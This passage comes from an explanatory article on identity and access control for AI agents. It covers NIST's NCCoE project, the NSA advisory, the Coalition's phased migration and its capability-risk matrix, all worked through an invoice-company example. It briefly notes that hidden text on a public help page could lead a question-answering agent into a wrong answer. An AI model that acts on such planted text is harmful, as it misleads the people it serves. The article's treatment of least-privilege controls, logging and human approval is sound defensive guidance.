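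The case for new infrastructure is stronger when agents deal with agents from other organisations. In another comment to NIST, astral100 (2026) called the focus on enterprise standards well-founded but asked NIST to include decentralised identifiers as well. Such an identifier points to a document with the agent's public keys and the addresses of its services, so two agents can recognise each other's keys without belonging to the same company directory. Hushmesh, an identity company, argues in a comment on NIST's post that without new infrastructure, each outside agent brings hidden dependencies. Whoever accepts the agent's credential also has to trust its operator's staff, key storage and policy systems, and these dependencies add up when several organisations' agents work together.

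Decentralised identifiers can be used alongside existing systems. The Coalition lists them among the formats for agents' identities, and it acknowledges that registering every agent in advance doesn't scale to the open internet. For unknown agents, it suggests checking a signed, short-lived credential on each request and giving read-only access by default. But a key that consistently belongs to the same agent doesn't show whether the agent's owner is honest, so a business still needs another reason to let a stranger's agent spend money.

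Guidance from the US National Security Agency seems stricter. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, published by the access-control vendor Permit.io, says the agency wants each agent to have its own keys and operators to keep a trusted registry, denying access to any agent outside it. That is sensible inside the invoice company, but an online shop that followed the registry rule literally would turn away its customers' shopping agents.

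### Where NIST's project stands

NIST's work on agent identity belongs to its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstrations of security technology with commercial products. Biometric Update quotes Galluzzo as saying that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of work, so it asked for comments first. Most of the responses had dozens of pages attached.

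The centre has since published a summary of those comments and decided to cover consumers' agents as well as companies'. In September 2026 it outlined a demonstration of how to identify, authenticate and authorize agents in software development and operations, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. In October, NIST published its ten principles, which include keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and recording the agent's actions in a log it can't alter.

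NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments" in mid-November. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The centre is accepting feedback continuously and releasing material as it goes. Biometric Update reports that the final product will be a practice guide with example systems, their configuration and lessons from the laboratory.

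The demonstrations could supply some of the missing evidence about cost, especially if they record how much work is needed to connect older services. In the meantime, companies can use the guidance on protecting tokens that NIST and CISA finished in September. According to Help Net Security, it covers signing keys, token lifetimes, revocation and logging for both ordinary programs and people.

### Moving over in phases

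A company with hundreds of service accounts can't replace them all at once. The Coalition proposes three cumulative phases:

| Phase | What the company does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Registers every agent, ends shared accounts and starts a log that nobody can alter | Each action leads to one agent |
| Contextual access | Gives riskier agents short-lived tokens and takes the task into account in access decisions | Riskier agents have no standing privileges |
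| Full system | Tracks delegation across organisations, checks access continuously, requires people to approve critical actions and finds new agents automatically | The company can show what any agent did and why it had permission |

The invoice company would already benefit greatly from the first phase if it gave each new account only the permissions its agent needs. The reader agent could no longer make payments. If the company instead copied the old account's broad role to three new accounts, its log would improve but its risk would not fall.

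The second phase would replace the payer's standing limit of $20,000 a day with a credential for each invoice. It makes sense to change the payer before the reader because the payer can do the most damage. Human approval of large payments and a way to find unregistered agents are still important, but the rest of the third phase matters less to this company as long as its agents stay inside its own systems.

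At each step, the company has to cancel the old credentials once the new ones work. Otherwise an agent with a limited token may still find an old key in a configuration file. The company also needs a plan for failures. The Coalition requires the gateways that check highly capable agents to refuse requests when they can't reach a decision, and to fall back on human approval or stop the agent. If a company switched back to the old service account during an outage, attackers would have a reason to cause outages.

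### Where a narrow service account is still enough

The Coalition sorts agents by what they can do and how much harm they could cause, and sets different requirements for each combination:

| Capability | Risk | Example | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answering questions from public information | A narrow service account with short-lived credentials, registration, basic logging and regular replacement of credentials |
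| High | Low | Automating internal work on low-impact data | Short-lived, scoped tokens and monitoring for unusual access |
| Low | High | Reading sensitive data without changing it | Attestation, credentials for each task and strict separation of customers' data |
| High | High | Handling payments, administration or personal data | Temporary identities, on-behalf-of tokens, token exchange, continuous checks and human approval |

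Capability depends on an autonomy scale from zero, for fixed scripts, to five, for agents with broad authority to make decisions. An agent that plans several steps within one area of work is at level three, which the Coalition counts as high. The Coalition's invoice agent is at this level and handles payments, so it belongs in the last row. The reader sub-agent only extracts details from confidential invoices, so it belongs in the third row.

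The first row covers few real agents. The Coalition's examples at the lowest levels are a scheduled data job, a chatbot with canned answers and a program that routes support tickets by fixed rules. These are ordinary programs because no language model chooses their actions, and a dedicated service account with a narrow role suits them well. Okta agrees that service apps remain the right choice for stable traffic between services.

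A simple agent can qualify too. Suppose the invoice company has an agent that answers suppliers' questions from a public help page. It has its own account, which can read only that page, and it starts no sub-agents. Hidden text could make it give a wrong answer, but an attacker couldn't use the account to read private data or pay anyone. An on-behalf-of token would add little, because every supplier may read the same page.

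If the company later lets this agent look up the status of a supplier's invoices, one supplier could try to get information about another. The agent would then belong in the third row and need a credential limited to the supplier who is asking. For an older service that accepts only a fixed key, the Coalition allows a narrowly scoped key that is monitored and frequently replaced, but only temporarily and for low-risk agents.
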